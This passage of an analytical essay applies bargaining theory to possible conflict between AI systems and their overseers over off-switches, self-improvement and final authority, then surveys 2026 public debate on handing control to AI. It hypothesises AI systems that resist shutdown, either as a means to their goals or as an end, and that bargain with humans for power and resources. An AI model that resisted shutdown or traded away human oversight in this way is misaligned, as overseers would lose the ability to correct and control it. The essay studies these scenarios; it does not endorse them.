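Goldstein thinks two disputes would be especially hard to settle by compromise. Humans would want to be able to turn AI systems off and to stop them from improving themselves, while the systems would want to prevent both. Any concession changes the balance of power, so the side that makes it will be weaker in the next negotiation.

The model leaves more room for compromise than he suggests. Suppose an AI system and its overseers are evenly matched and a fight would destroy a fifth of what they dispute. Both sides would prefer any split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting. An off-switch that raised the humans' chance of winning to 0.9 would lower that range to between 0.08 and 0.28. The two ranges don't overlap, so the AI could not rely on any promise that would be good enough for it to accept the switch.

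If a weaker switch, perhaps one that stops only some copies of the system, raises the humans' chance of winning to 0.6, the range moves to between 0.32 and 0.52. An even split is then acceptable both before and after the humans install the switch. They gain nothing by breaking the deal, since they would expect only 0.48 from a fight. With d at 0.2, some split is acceptable both before and after as long as the switch changes the odds by 25 percentage points or less. The same limit applies to an agreement that lets an AI system improve itself a little. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational parties can bargain through gradual shifts in power, and worries most about sudden ones.

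A large shift in power creates a commitment problem, which an enforcer could solve by guaranteeing the agreed shares. Goldstein's AI resists being turned off because it can't pursue its goal while it is off. This reason is instrumental, so the AI may accept another way of achieving its goal. A paperclip maximizer would let its overseers turn it off if it were certain that they would then make more paperclips than it could expect to get by fighting. A system that valued its own continued operation above everything else would refuse. Its overseers could still agree to leave it running, unless they valued the power to turn it off just as highly.

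### Whether final authority can be shared

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should give to superintelligent AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would hand over authority to such systems and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke against a handover.

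Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to an Axios article by calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Axios stood by the article. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, disputes Amodei's denial and cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover.

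The participants differ over whether human control is a means or an end. Supporters of handing decisions to AI argue that once it prevents disasters better than any person could, keeping human control becomes irrational or even unethical. That follows if control matters only for its results. But Amodei has said that people will sometimes want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis, in which God gives dominion over the Earth to humanity and not, as he put it, to robots or agents. Both men treat self-government as something like a sacred value.

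Most authority is easy to divide. Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In *AI: 'Handoverism'*, Parekh (2026) lists five visions of handing control to AI, including a "Night Watchman", a "Parliament of Angels" and "God".

Final authority is harder to share. Someone has to decide which questions the AI controls and whether people can take that control back. If people can revoke every power they delegate, they keep final authority however much they delegate. Requiring both humans and AI to consent to any change would share that authority, but it would favor whichever side prefers the status quo. People could also keep final authority in law but lose the ability to use it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any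 more.

Final authority can't be divided, but like first place in AI, it need not prevent a bargain. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched and each expects a fight to yield 0.4 of the total value at stake. Other goods can then compensate the side without final authority, unless that authority is worth more than 0.6. If humans hold it sacred and the AI wants it only as a means, humans can keep it and give the AI resources. The AI would then need some guarantee that humans won't use their authority to take those resources back. Values alone rule out a bargain if both sides rank final authority above everything else and at least one refuses to draw lots for it. Anthropic says it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. If such training works, the AI side won't want final authority for its own sake.

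Expectations may determine, before anyone negotiates, whether a bargain is possible. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported on a lecture by Dean Ball of OpenAI, which became his essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). Ball said that people in the industry agree on a future run by AI because they think it's inevitable, not because they think it's good. In *Handing over humanity*, an employee of a large AI lab told Teslo (2026) that rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. He was comparing a handover with his disagreement outcome. If humans came to believe that their chance of keeping control by force was 0.1 instead of 0.5, the least they would accept would fall from 0.4 to 0.08. They might then agree to a handover they would once have fought, even though their values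 hadn't changed.
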